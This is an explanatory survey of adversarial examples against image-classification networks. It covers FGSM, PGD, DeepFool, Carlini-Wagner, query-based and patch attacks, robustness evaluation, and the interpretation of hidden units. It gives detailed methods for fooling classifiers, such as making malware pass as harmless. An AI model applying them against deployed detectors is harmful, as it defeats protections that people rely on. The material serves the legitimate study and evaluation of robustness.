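# Adversarial examples in deep vision networks: attack, defence and the interpretation of hidden units

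## Adversarial images and hidden units

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning system gets it wrong. With images, the alteration is usually too faint for a person to notice. For example, an image-recognition network may label an altered photograph of a dog as an ostrich, though a person still sees a dog.

Adversarial images are a security problem because many people want to get past spam filters and malware detectors. They also interest researchers who study hidden units, the intermediate numbers a network computes between the pixels and the label. Much of the work on deep networks in both areas goes back to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which coined the term "adversarial example" and also reported an odd result about hidden units. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev,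 Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology guide from the US standards agency NIST, traces the general problem back to theoretical work in 1988 and attacks on spam filters in 2004. It also credits Biggio and colleagues with finding gradient-based attacks independently in 2013.

### Images, scores and gradients

A digital image is a list of numbers. Each pixel of a colour image has three, for red, green and blue, and most files store each one in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255. Software usually rescales these values to run from 0 to 1, so one step of brightness is 1/255. An image from MNIST, a collection of greyscale handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 numbers. One from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072. Photographs from ImageNet, the standard large collection with a thousand classes, are typically fed to a network as about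 150,000 numbers. An image can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each number, so changing the image moves the point.

A classifier is a function $f$ that takes such a list $x$ and returns one score for each class. These scores, or logits, can be any real numbers, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer. Softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The loss is a number that measures how badly the output fits the correct label $y$. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network assigns to $y$. It is close to 0 when that probability is close to 1, is about 2.3 when the probability is 0.1, and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0.

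The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes. In training, each slope is the rate at which the loss would change if one of the network's weights, its adjustable numbers, rose a little. The training algorithm nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker leaves the weights alone and uses the same procedure, backpropagation, to compute slopes for the pixels. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 of these slopes, one for each colour value, and the sign of each slope shows whether raising or lowering that value would increase the loss. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which uses the slopes to take one step of fixed size. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps.

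### What counts as an adversarial example

The formal definition has two parts. Write $\delta$ for the perturbation, meaning the list of changes to the pixel values, and $\Delta$ for the set of perturbations that the rules allow. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, call a perturbation successful if

$$\arg\max_{c} f(x+\delta)_c \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad \delta \in \Delta .$$

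The top-scoring class must be wrong, and the change must be permitted. Without the second condition, an attacker could paint an actual ostrich over the dog, so researchers choose $\Delta$ small enough that $y$ is still the correct label for every image in range.

This version is untargeted, meaning that the attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong answer. In a targeted attack, the adversary picks a class $t$ in advance and succeeds only if the network outputs $t$. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of malware detection, where an attacker wants a malicious program to be classified as harmless and gains little from the opposite error.

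Most work defines $\Delta$ by a norm, which measures the size of $\delta$, and a limit epsilon ($\varepsilon$), also called the perturbation budget. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is the ordinary length of $\delta$, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The usual budgets are 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in L-infinity for ImageNet.

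The two norms allow different kinds of perturbation. Under the L-infinity budget, an attacker may change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by eight brightness steps each. That perturbation has an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget of 0.5. Spread evenly, the L2 budget allows a change of little more than two steps per value, but an attacker may instead use all of it on a single colour value and shift that value by half its range.

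Perturbation limits of 4/255 and 8/255 rest on convention and on the judgement that a person would still give the image the same label. Goodfellow and colleagues had a principled argument for a smaller limit. Eight-bit storage discards differences below 1/255, so a classifier has no good reason to react to changes smaller than that. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that norm limits match real threats poorly. Someone who puts stickers on a road sign, for example, need not keep each pixel change within 8/255. Carlini and colleagues still defend norm limits because such limits make robustness measurable, and because a network that fails inside a tiny norm ball will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker too. Success inside the ball is much weaker evidence that the network would withstand such an attacker.

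The norm and epsilon are part of the threat model, which specifies the attacker's goal, permitted changes and knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the network, including its weights, and so can compute gradients. A black-box attacker can at most submit images and see the network's outputs. Carlini and colleagues want evaluations to assume the white-box case, following the principle, held by cryptographers since the nineteenth century, that a design should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. A network that withstands white-box attacks also withstands black-box ones, but the reverse does not follow.

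### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the upper bound

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every perturbation in $\Delta$. The two can differ greatly. On the CIFAR-10 leaderboard of RobustBench, a public benchmark by Croce and colleagues, an ordinarily trained network has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0.0% at 8/255. The top entry, which had special training, has 93.68% and 73.71%. Most defended networks do much worse than the top entry. The 98 that Bunzel (2026) took from the same leaderboard for *VanillaBench* average 87.49% and 53.44%.

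All of these robust accuracy figures are upper bounds on the true values. An image counts as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under every permitted perturbation. Checking all of them is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so nobody computes robust accuracy exactly for a large network. Evaluators instead run an attack and count the images that survive it. A successful attack proves that an image is not robust, but an image that survives may be safe or may have a perturbation that the attack was too weak to find. A better attack can therefore lower the figure but never raise it. Random testing would be even less reliable. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure in a system that fails once in a billion trials.

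Results in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) show this effect in a group of ImageNet networks under two attacks at 4/255. One network classified 48.4% of the images correctly under PGD with 100 steps, but 42.4% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks run in sequence. For many of the others, the drop was closer to two or three percentage points.

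AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. *MeanSparse* (2024) reported a record robust accuracy of 75.28% on CIFAR-10, up from 73.71%, after adding an operation to the hidden layers of the leading network. The leaderboard now lists the modified network at 73.10%, slightly below the original, because a later attack took the added operation into account. Bunzel's 2026 survey, which tabulates AutoAttack results, still lists 75.28% as the best score.

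Certified methods prove that no permitted perturbation can change the network's answer on a given image. They give a lower bound on robust accuracy, but the bound is often very loose, so Croce and colleagues left these methods out of the benchmark.

### Hidden units and directions

A deep network computes a series of lists of numbers, called layers, between the pixels and the class scores. In the simplest kind of layer, the network computes each number by taking a weighted sum of the numbers in the previous layer, then applying a simple nonlinear step such as replacing negative results with zero. Each number in these layers is a hidden unit, or neuron, and its value for a particular image is its activation.

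Vision networks mostly use convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at each position in the image, producing a grid of activations for each set. The word "neuron" can therefore mean either one position in the grid or the entire grid, called a channel. Interpretability researchers often treat the channel as the unit, since all its positions respond to the same pattern.

The full list of activations in one layer, for an image $x$, is that layer's representation of the image, written $\phi(x)$. Like the image, it is a point in a space, but this space has one axis per hidden unit, so each unit's activation is one coordinate. A direction $v$ assigns a weight to each unit, and its value for an image is the sum of the activations multiplied by their weights. If a layer has three units with activations 2, 0 and 1, the direction with weights 0.6, 0 and 0.8 has the value 0.6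 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. This weighted sum is the inner product $\langle \phi(x), v\rangle$, and a single unit is the special case in which $v$ has a 1 in one place and zeros elsewhere.

A property of an image, such as the presence of fur, may not have its own unit. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a unit in the vision network InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. They could find nothing that the three had in common. They suspected that networks represent more features by spreading each one over many units, an arrangement they called superposition. If that is right, someone who inspects units one at a time will not isolate these features, because each corresponds to a combination of units.

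### The first finding: random directions look meaningful

Before 2013, researchers commonly studied a unit by collecting the images that activated it most and looking for a shared theme. Szegedy and colleagues took images that the network had not trained on and found those that activated a single unit most. As a control, they also found those with the highest value along a random direction $v$. They did this for a convolutional network trained on MNIST and for AlexNet, the convolutional network whose ImageNet results had made deep learning famous the year before.

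Images selected using random directions looked as coherent as those selected using individual units. On MNIST, one unit picked out digits with a round stroke at the bottom, and one random direction picked out digits with a loop at the lower left. On ImageNet, each set of images also seemed to have a theme. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the information about meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole rather than in individual units.

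The evidence was thin, however. The researchers judged rows of pictures by eye and did not count how often a theme appeared. On MNIST, a row often contained only one or two different digits, and any nine handwritten 2s have some stroke in common. The method also covers only the images at the very top of the range, as Szegedy and colleagues acknowledged.

In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues counted how many distinct human-labelled concepts matched at least one of the 256 channels in the fifth convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. When they rotated the representation at random, so that each new axis was a mixture of the old units, the count fell by 80%. The rotation weakened the match between concepts and axes but destroyed no information. The next layer could undo it, so the network could classify exactly as well as before. *Interpreting Deep Visual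 Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer treatment, also reports a significant drop in a second network.

These results conflict less than they appear to. *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes experience in which random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than units do, which is consistent with both results. The strong 2013 claim that there is no difference at all has not held up, but the weaker claim that a coherent set of top images is poor evidence that a unit is special still holds.

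### The second finding: tiny perturbations cause errors

The other half of the paper tested an assumption that hardly anyone had thought to doubt, that a network which classifies an image correctly will do the same for all images very close to it. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the nearest exception. Given an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$, they sought the perturbation $r$ that solves

$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l,$$

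with every value of $x+r$ kept between 0 and 1, so that the result is still a legal image. No one can solve this exactly for a deep network. They therefore minimised an easier quantity,

$$c\,|r| + \mathrm{loss}_f(x+r,\,l),$$

in which the first term penalises large changes and the second penalises any output other than $l$. The constant $c$ sets the balance between them, and a search over $c$ looked for a small perturbation that still produced the wrong label. The optimiser was box-constrained L-BFGS, a standard routine that uses recent gradients to estimate how the slope itself is changing; "box-constrained" refers to the limits on the pixel values. The attack is white-box and targeted. Unlike most later work it fixes no epsilon. It measures how small a successful change can be, and since the search is only approximate, a smaller one may exist.

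"Intriguing properties of neural networks" reports adversarial examples for every network and every image tested. The networks included AlexNet, several small networks for MNIST, and a network with about a billion weights trained on unlabelled YouTube images. On AlexNet, the average distortion, measured as the root-mean-square change per pixel, was 0.0065 over 64 random images. On a scale from 0 to 1, that is less than two of the 255 steps of brightness. In the AlexNet examples printed in the paper, the network labelled every altered image an ostrich.

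On MNIST, the damage done by a perturbation depended on its direction, not just its size. A network with two hidden layers of 200 units had a test error of 1.54%, and adversarial perturbations with an average distortion of 0.065 were enough to reduce its accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, about fifteen times larger, left the digits barely readable, yet the network still classified 51% of them correctly.

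The effect also does not depend on hidden units, since the attack worked on three linear MNIST classifiers that had none. Fooling the most heavily regularised of these took about twice the distortion, 0.14, but that model misclassified 20% of ordinary test images.

Szegedy and colleagues were most surprised that the perturbations also fooled other networks. They split the MNIST training set in half, trained two networks of different design on one half and a third network on the other, and then tested the third on images made to fool the first two. The third network's error rate on unaltered test images was 2.1%.

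| Perturbation fed to the third network | Error at distortion of about 0.06 | Error when enlarged to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Made against a network of the same design | 5.9% | 43% |
| Made against a network of a different design | 5.1% | 22% |
| Random noise | 2.4% | 2.7% |

At their original size, the perturbations transferred on only about one image in seventeen. When slightly enlarged, they were many times more harmful than noise of the same size. This makes it hard to dismiss adversarial examples as quirks of one training run, although the measurements come from small, non-convolutional networks trained on handwritten digits. For convolutional networks, the paper reports only a preliminary observation from AlexNet.

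### What the paper left open about hidden units

Szegedy and colleagues made one attempt to follow a perturbation through the hidden layers. For each layer of AlexNet, they calculated the largest factor by which it could stretch a difference between two inputs. The factors ranged from 2.75 in the first layer to 11 in the fifth. Multiplied across all eight layers, ignoring the network's normalisation steps, they allow a change to grow almost 800,000-fold. This is a worst case, and real images may not come near it. A small product would have ruled out adversarial examples, but one this large shows only that they are possible.

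Mixing adversarial examples into the training data lowered the test error of a small MNIST network to below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% with ordinary regularisation. The gain appeared only when the researchers perturbed the outputs of each layer as well as the images, and perturbing the higher layers seemed to help most.

Neither result connects the paper's two findings. The stretching factors limit how far a representation can move, but they do not identify which directions it moves along, or whether those directions mean anything to a person. Nor do they explain why the same perturbation should fool a network trained on different images. Szegedy and colleagues offered only one explanation, that adversarial images might be extremely rare and yet lie close to almost every ordinary image, as the rational numbers lie close to every real number. They said they did not know how often such images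 occur.

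## How adversarial images are generated

The search that Szegedy and colleagues used in 2013 was slow. In *DeepFool* (2015), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard timed it on a 2015 laptop, and a single CIFAR-10 image took more than 50 seconds on one network. At that speed, attacking all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take almost six days. Later methods are faster, find smaller perturbations or do without gradients. Researchers still fix the threat model first, then choose a loss and a method for optimizing it, and finally check the result.

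### Fixing the threat model

The choices in a threat model can change the results as much as a better algorithm would. In a targeted attack, for example, some wrong classes are much easier to reach than others. When Carlini and Wagner (2016) pushed CIFAR-10 images towards various wrong classes in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, the L2 length of the perturbation averaged 0.17 for the easiest class, 0.33 for a random class and 0.51 for the hardest.

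The threat model must also state when the attacker acts. Websites and messaging services compress most images, which can remove part of an earlier perturbation. In *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who acts after compression. On CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes, a one-step attack with an epsilon of 0.03 cut the accuracy of ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, to 23.4%. When the attack followed JPEG compression, accuracy fell to 8.5%. Evans and colleagues attribute the difference to compression leaving images closer to the boundary between classes. Some of the difference may also arise because epsilon limits only the change made after compression, so the final image can lie further than epsilon from the original photograph.

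With the rules settled, there are two ways to pose the problem. An attacker with a fixed budget makes the loss $L$ as large as possible:

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(x+\delta, y).$$

FGSM and PGD work within a fixed perturbation budget, epsilon, so their results give robust accuracy at only that value. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack instead minimise the size of the perturbation needed to produce a wrong answer. Researchers can use the resulting sizes across a set of images to estimate robust accuracy at any epsilon.

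### Choosing a loss

The attacker wants the network to assign a wrong label, but this goal has no useful gradient because the label stays the same until the image crosses a decision boundary, where it changes abruptly. Gradient attacks therefore need a smooth loss function to optimize in place of the label itself.

Cross-entropy is the usual choice of loss, since the network's training code already computes it, but it works badly on very confident networks. The slope of cross-entropy with respect to the correct class's logit is $p_y - 1$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives the correct class. If the network is 99.9999% sure of the correct class, the slope is only one millionth in size, and if it is slightly more confident, the computer may round the slope to zero.

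Carlini and Wagner compared seven losses for targeted attacks. The one they settled on uses the logits $f(x')_i$ directly:

$$h(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} f(x')_i - f(x')_t,\; 0\right).$$

This loss is the gap between the logit of the target class $t$ and the highest logit among the other classes, and it reaches zero when the two are equal. On MNIST with random targets, attacks using this loss always succeeded, with an average L2 perturbation length of 3.47. Attacks using cross-entropy also always succeeded, but their perturbations averaged 4.35. When the gap was calculated from probabilities instead of logits, only 44% of attacks succeeded.

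Some losses work poorly for generating adversarial images because of the shape of softmax. Along a straight line from the original image to the adversarial one, the target's logit rises almost steadily, but its probability stays near zero for much of the way and then rises sharply. Carlini and Wagner found that the gradient of one such loss was about $2^{-20}$ at the original image and about one half at the adversarial image, so no single weighting of the loss against the size of the perturbation could work throughout the search.

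For an untargeted attack, the matching quantity is the correct class's logit minus the highest of the others. The attacker pushes it below zero.

### One step: FGSM and the linearity argument

FGSM comes from treating the loss as a straight line near the image. Write $g$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. For a small perturbation,

$$L(x+\delta, y) \approx L(x,y) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i .$$

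Each term in the sum involves only one pixel value, and the L-infinity budget lets each $\delta_i$ lie anywhere between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. The attacker can therefore maximise the terms separately. If $g_i$ is positive, the best choice is $+\varepsilon$, and if it is negative, $-\varepsilon$. Together these choices give

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(g),$$

after which the attacker clips any value below 0 or above 1. The predicted rise in the loss is $\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$, and the whole attack takes one pass of backpropagation. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the target class and subtracts the signed step instead of adding it. Under an L2 budget, the best direction is the gradient itself, rescaled to length epsilon.

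The same arithmetic is the core of an argument about why adversarial examples exist. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that even a purely linear score, $w^\top x$, is easy to shift if the image has enough pixels. Suppose that a score depends on 3,072 inputs, as for a CIFAR-10 image, and that every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. With an epsilon of 8/255, an attacker who matches the sign of each change to the sign of its weight shifts the score by

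$$3{,}072 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.96 .$$

Now let coin flips decide the signs. Most of the changes cancel out, and the typical shift is

$$\sqrt{3{,}072} \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.017 .$$

Both perturbations change every value by eight brightness steps and look like faint noise to a person, but one moves the score about 55 times as far as the other. If the score is the difference between two classes' logits, a shift of 0.96 multiplies the odds between them by about 2.6, while a shift of 0.017 barely changes the odds.

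For $n$ inputs with an average weight size of $m$, the aligned shift is $\varepsilon m n$, and with weights of equal size the random shift is about $\varepsilon m \sqrt{n}$. The aligned shift is therefore about $\sqrt{n}$ times the random shift, or nearly 390 times for an ImageNet photograph with about 150,000 values. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that many invisible changes can add up to one large change in the output, even without the highly curved functions that earlier explanations had assumed. The argument depends on $m$ staying much the same as $n$ grows. If networks with larger inputs learn smaller weights, the aligned shift is still about $\sqrt{n}$ times the random shift, but it need not grow with $n$.

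Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that they are close enough to linear to be vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. Designers favour units such as ReLU, which pass positive values through unchanged, because nearly linear networks are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues tested their idea with FGSM. On MNIST, with an epsilon of 0.25, it caused a classifier with no hidden layers to get 99.9% of test digits wrong. A deeper network got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its mistakes. An epsilon of 0.25 is large, but almost all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank paper, and people can still read the digits.

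For a linear model that separates two classes, FGSM finds the most damaging perturbation within the budget. The error rate of Goodfellow and colleagues' model for telling 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99% under FGSM. For a deep network, FGSM relies on a straight-line approximation that is often too inaccurate over a step of ordinary size. Evans and colleagues report that a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with 94.98% clean accuracy kept 18.72% under FGSM at an epsilon of 0.06, but 0% under PGD. The gap is much wider for targeted attacks. In Carlini and Wagner's tests on ImageNet with random targets, FGSM succeeded on 2% of images at any epsilon, while taking many small steps succeeded on 99%.

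### Many steps: PGD

PGD recomputes the gradient as it goes. Kurakin and colleagues had already repeated FGSM in small steps, and Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, added random starting points and studied the method in detail. The update is

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\left(x^{k} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^{k}, y)\right)\right),$$

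where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection, the operation that returns the image to the permitted range. The full procedure is:

1. Pick a random starting point within epsilon of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient there and move every pixel value by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Project. Under an L-infinity budget, this means clipping each value to within epsilon of its original and to the range from 0 to 1.
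4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. Restart from a new random point, and count the attack as successful if any of the runs produces a wrong label.

Suppose a pixel's original value is 100 on a scale from 0 to 255, epsilon is 8 and the step size is 2. If the pixel has reached 107 and the gradient still points up, the next step takes it to 109 and the projection brings it back to 108. Under an L2 budget, the attacker instead shrinks the whole perturbation to length epsilon whenever it exceeds that length.

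The step size has to suit the number of steps. Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST with an epsilon of 0.3, and 7 steps of 2/255 on CIFAR-10 with an epsilon of 8/255. In both cases the steps add up to more than epsilon, so the search can reach the edge of the range and still change direction. The search stays near its start if the steps are too small, and jumps from one side of the range to the other if they are too large.

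Extra steps and restarts matter most against networks that have some resistance to attack. Mądry and colleagues attacked a robust MNIST network trained on PGD images. Its accuracy was 95.6% under FGSM, 93.2% under one 40-step run of PGD, 91.8% with 100 steps, and 89.3% with 100 steps and 20 restarts. The accuracy of their robust CIFAR-10 network was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps, and 45.8% with 20 steps.

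PGD might get stuck because the loss of a deep network has many local maxima, points where every small move makes the loss fall, and some could be far higher than others. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended in different places, with perturbations almost at right angles to one another, but the final losses were nearly the same. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD. If so, a network that resists PGD resists every attack of that kind. The evidence was good for the networks and budgets they tested, but the conjecture does not cover attacks that do not use gradients.

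### Finding the smallest perturbation

DeepFool starts from the geometry of a linear classifier. With two classes and a score $f(x) = w^\top x + b$ whose sign decides the label, the boundary is the flat surface where $f(x) = 0$. The shortest way to reach it is at a right angle:

$$r = -\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w .$$

If $w$ is (3, 4) and the score is 10, the perturbation is (−1.2, −1.6), which has length 2. For a deep network, DeepFool replaces the score with its linear approximation at the current point, moves to where that approximation equals zero, and repeats until the label changes.

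When there are many classes, each wrong class has its own boundary. DeepFool estimates the distance to the boundary with class $k$ by dividing the gap between the logits of class $k$ and the original class by the length of the difference between their gradients, then steps towards the nearest boundary. The process tends to end exactly on a boundary, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues lengthen the final perturbation by 2% to push the image across.

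On a CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per image, and its perturbations averaged 2.3% of the image's L2 length. FGSM took 0.18 seconds, but its perturbations averaged 12%. On the ImageNet network GoogLeNet, the averages were 0.19% for DeepFool and 4.7% for FGSM. The comparison favours DeepFool, because FGSM is designed for the L-infinity norm and the test measured L2 length. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also used a single FGSM epsilon for all images, the smallest that fooled the network on 90% of them.

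DeepFool is greedy and is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation, though Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues believed it came close. A year later, Carlini and Wagner found perturbations about a third as long on ImageNet, averaging 0.32 against DeepFool's 0.91. On CIFAR-10, theirs were a fifth as long, at 0.17 against 0.85.

Their attack goes back to the 2013 formulation and improves each part of it. It minimises

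$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot h(x+\delta),$$

where $h$ is the logit gap and $c$ sets how much a wrong label matters compared with a short perturbation. Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, and simply clipping them can confuse an optimiser that remembers its earlier steps. Carlini and Wagner avoid the problem by introducing a new variable $w$ and writing the image as

$$x + \delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tanh(w) + 1\right).$$

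Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, every value of $w$ gives a valid image, and an ordinary optimiser can search over $w$ without limits on its value. Carlini and Wagner used Adam, a standard variant of gradient descent that adapts its step sizes.

If the constant $c$ is too small, the optimiser keeps the perturbation short but never changes the label, and if it is too large, the optimiser changes the label quickly without keeping the perturbation short. The best value is usually the smallest one that works, and Carlini and Wagner look for it by binary search. When comparing loss functions, they tried 20 values of $c$ for each image and ran 10,000 steps for each value, though 1,000 steps were nearly always enough.

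Another setting, $\kappa$, changes the zero in the formula for $h$ to $-\kappa$, so the optimiser continues until the target class leads by a margin of $\kappa$. This makes the perturbation larger, but the resulting images are more likely to fool other networks.

The L-infinity version needs a different penalty because its norm depends only on the largest change, so gradient descent keeps shrinking one value while another grows. Carlini and Wagner penalise every change above a threshold and lower the threshold by a tenth each time the attack succeeds with every change below it. A third version limits the number of altered pixels. It starts by allowing every pixel to change, then repeatedly freezes whichever contributes least. On ImageNet it changed the label by altering an average of 48 pixels out of almost 90,000.

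Carlini and Wagner's attacks improve greatly on earlier ones in L2 distance and in the number of pixels changed. Under L-infinity, a simple iterative method that repeats FGSM steps comes close with about a tenth of the computation. Carlini and Wagner describe their attacks as never worse than earlier ones, but by their own figures, the easiest wrong class on CIFAR-10 required an L-infinity change of 0.0092 with their attack and 0.0078 with repeated FGSM steps.

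| Method | What the attacker fixes | Work per image | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Epsilon | One gradient | A first check, or making many images cheaply |
| PGD | Epsilon, step size, number of steps | One gradient per step, times the number of restarts | Robust accuracy at a stated budget |
| DeepFool | Nothing beyond the norm | One gradient per class at each step | A quick estimate of the distance to the nearest wrong class |
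| Carlini-Wagner | The target class | Thousands of steps for each value of $c$ | A close estimate of that distance, or a network with extreme confidence |

### Checking the result

An adversarial image may stop working when it is saved as a file, because the optimiser treats pixel values as continuous but an 8-bit image stores each value as one of only 256 levels. This rounding has little effect on a perturbation of 0.1, but it matters a great deal for Carlini and Wagner's L-infinity attack on ImageNet, which could produce any chosen label by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel value. Carlini and Wagner therefore test the image after rounding and, if the attack no longer works, adjust single pixel values until it does.

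The network's prediction on the original image also needs checking, because if it is already wrong, an untargeted attack "succeeds" without changing the image. Researchers either leave such images out or count them separately.

If an attack finds no adversarial images, the attack itself may have malfunctioned, and the network may still be vulnerable. Defensive distillation, a defence from 2015, is the standard example. It divides the softmax inputs by a constant such as 100 during training and removes the division when the network is in use. In early tests, this cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

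Carlini and Wagner found that the defence worked mainly by causing the gradients used in the attacks to round to zero. To compensate for the division, the network learned logits about a hundred times larger, with their average total size rising from 5.8 to 482. Without the division, softmax then gave probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the gradient rounded to exactly zero in 32-bit arithmetic. FGSM takes the sign of the gradient, and the sign of zero is zero, so it returned the original image unchanged. The logit-gap attack bypasses softmax, and it succeeded on every image. The defence did increase the average perturbation, from 0.33 to 0.60 for random targets on CIFAR-10.

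This kind of failure is easy to spot by printing the gradients. The reported accuracy alone can also show that an attack failed. Mądry and colleagues cite a paper that reported 70% accuracy under an epsilon of 0.7. With pixel values between 0 and 1, any epsilon of 0.5 or more allows the attacker to turn every image into the same flat grey. Since no classifier can tell identical images apart, a working attack should have reduced accuracy to chance.

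If PGD breaks many more images with a hundred random restarts than with ten, a thousand may well break more still. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) reports an extreme case, in which the accuracy of an MNIST defence called clean logit pairing was 62.4% under one run of PGD and 4.1% under 10,000. Defences like this, whose gradients are unhelpful to an attacker, are one reason evaluators also use attacks that need no gradients and adapt attacks to each defence.

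### Searching with queries

A black-box attacker who can submit images and read the scores can search for an adversarial image by trial and error. Some attacks estimate the gradient from how the scores respond to small changes, which takes many queries because an image has so many values. Square Attack changes a random square of the image, without estimating the gradient, and keeps the change if it narrows the gap between the correct class's score and the highest score of any other class.

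The L-infinity version of the attack begins by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each with random colour changes of $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$. At each step, it picks a random position and sets the perturbation in a square there to $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$, with one random sign for each colour channel. Nearly every value of the perturbation therefore stays at the edge of the permitted range, where successful perturbations usually lie. The squares shrink on a fixed schedule, starting at 50 pixels wide for a 224 × 224 image. The search stops when the network first mislabels the image.

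The shape matters because each filter in a convolutional layer looks at a small square patch of the image. For a given number of altered pixels, a compact square fills the largest number of these patches completely, so it can change the first layer's activations the most. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this on ResNet-50, an ImageNet network, with an epsilon of 0.05. Squares needed an average of 73 queries, compared with 339 for the same number of pixels scattered at random. The squares fooled the network on every image within the limit of 10,000 queries, with a median of 11. On VGG-16 the median was one, so the opening stripes alone fooled that network on at least half of the images.

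A search this simple should do worse than one that can see the gradients. When it does better, the gradient attack has failed. Andriushchenko and colleagues demonstrated this with the robust MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues, which had been trained against L-infinity attacks. They attacked it under an L2 budget instead:

| L2 budget | Accuracy under PGD, 1 start | PGD, 10 starts | PGD, 100 starts | Square Attack, 1 run |
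|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 79.6% | 67.4% | 59.8% | 16.7% |
| 2.5 | 69.2% | 51.3% | 36.0% | 2.4% |
| 3.0 | 57.6% | 29.8% | 12.7% | 0.6% |

Mądry and colleagues had tested the same network under L2 with PGD and reported quite good accuracy even at a budget of 4.5, but the network was not as robust as that test suggested. Their result under the L-infinity budget used in training held up much better. Square Attack reduced accuracy to 88.25%, close to the 88.13% reached by the best gradient attack then known and only about a point below the 89.3% they had reported.

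Decision-based attacks use only the network's final label. Some start from an image that the network already gets wrong and move it towards the original, keeping it misclassified. Decision-based attacks generally need more queries than attacks that can use the network's scores.

### Universal perturbations and patches

All the methods so far make a new perturbation for each image. A universal perturbation is a single $\delta$, still within the budget, that changes the network's answer on most images it is added to. The attacker maximises the average loss over a collection of images:

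$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[ L(x+\delta, y) \right].$$

A single perturbation can be computed once and then added to each new image to attack it. Because it cannot exploit the details of any one image, it usually has to be larger than one made for a single image. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes work from the same year in which researchers found such a perturbation for each network they examined. These perturbations also fooled other ImageNet networks, although the work covered only untargeted attacks.

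An attacker using a printed patch may give the pixels inside a small area any colours but must leave the rest of the picture unchanged. The patch is easy to see, but it does not change the correct label, since a banana with a sticker beside it is still a banana. Like stickers on a road sign, patches fall outside the usual L-infinity and L2 budgets.

A patch also has to work in front of a camera, where the attacker does not control the distance, angle or lighting. Attackers usually paste the patch into many training images at random positions, sizes and rotations, and optimise the average loss over all of them. Printing also limits the patch's colours, since a printer cannot reproduce every colour on a screen. Carlini and Wagner note that ordinary per-image perturbations can survive photography too, but each is made for one image, while a patch works in any scene.

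### Attacks through a substitute network

A black-box attacker can also exploit transfer between networks, which Szegedy and colleagues found on MNIST. The attacker makes adversarial images on a substitute, a different network whose weights are available, and then tries them on the target. Making the images requires no queries to the target. If no suitable substitute is available, the attacker can train one on images that the target has labelled, as Papernot and colleagues did in 2016.

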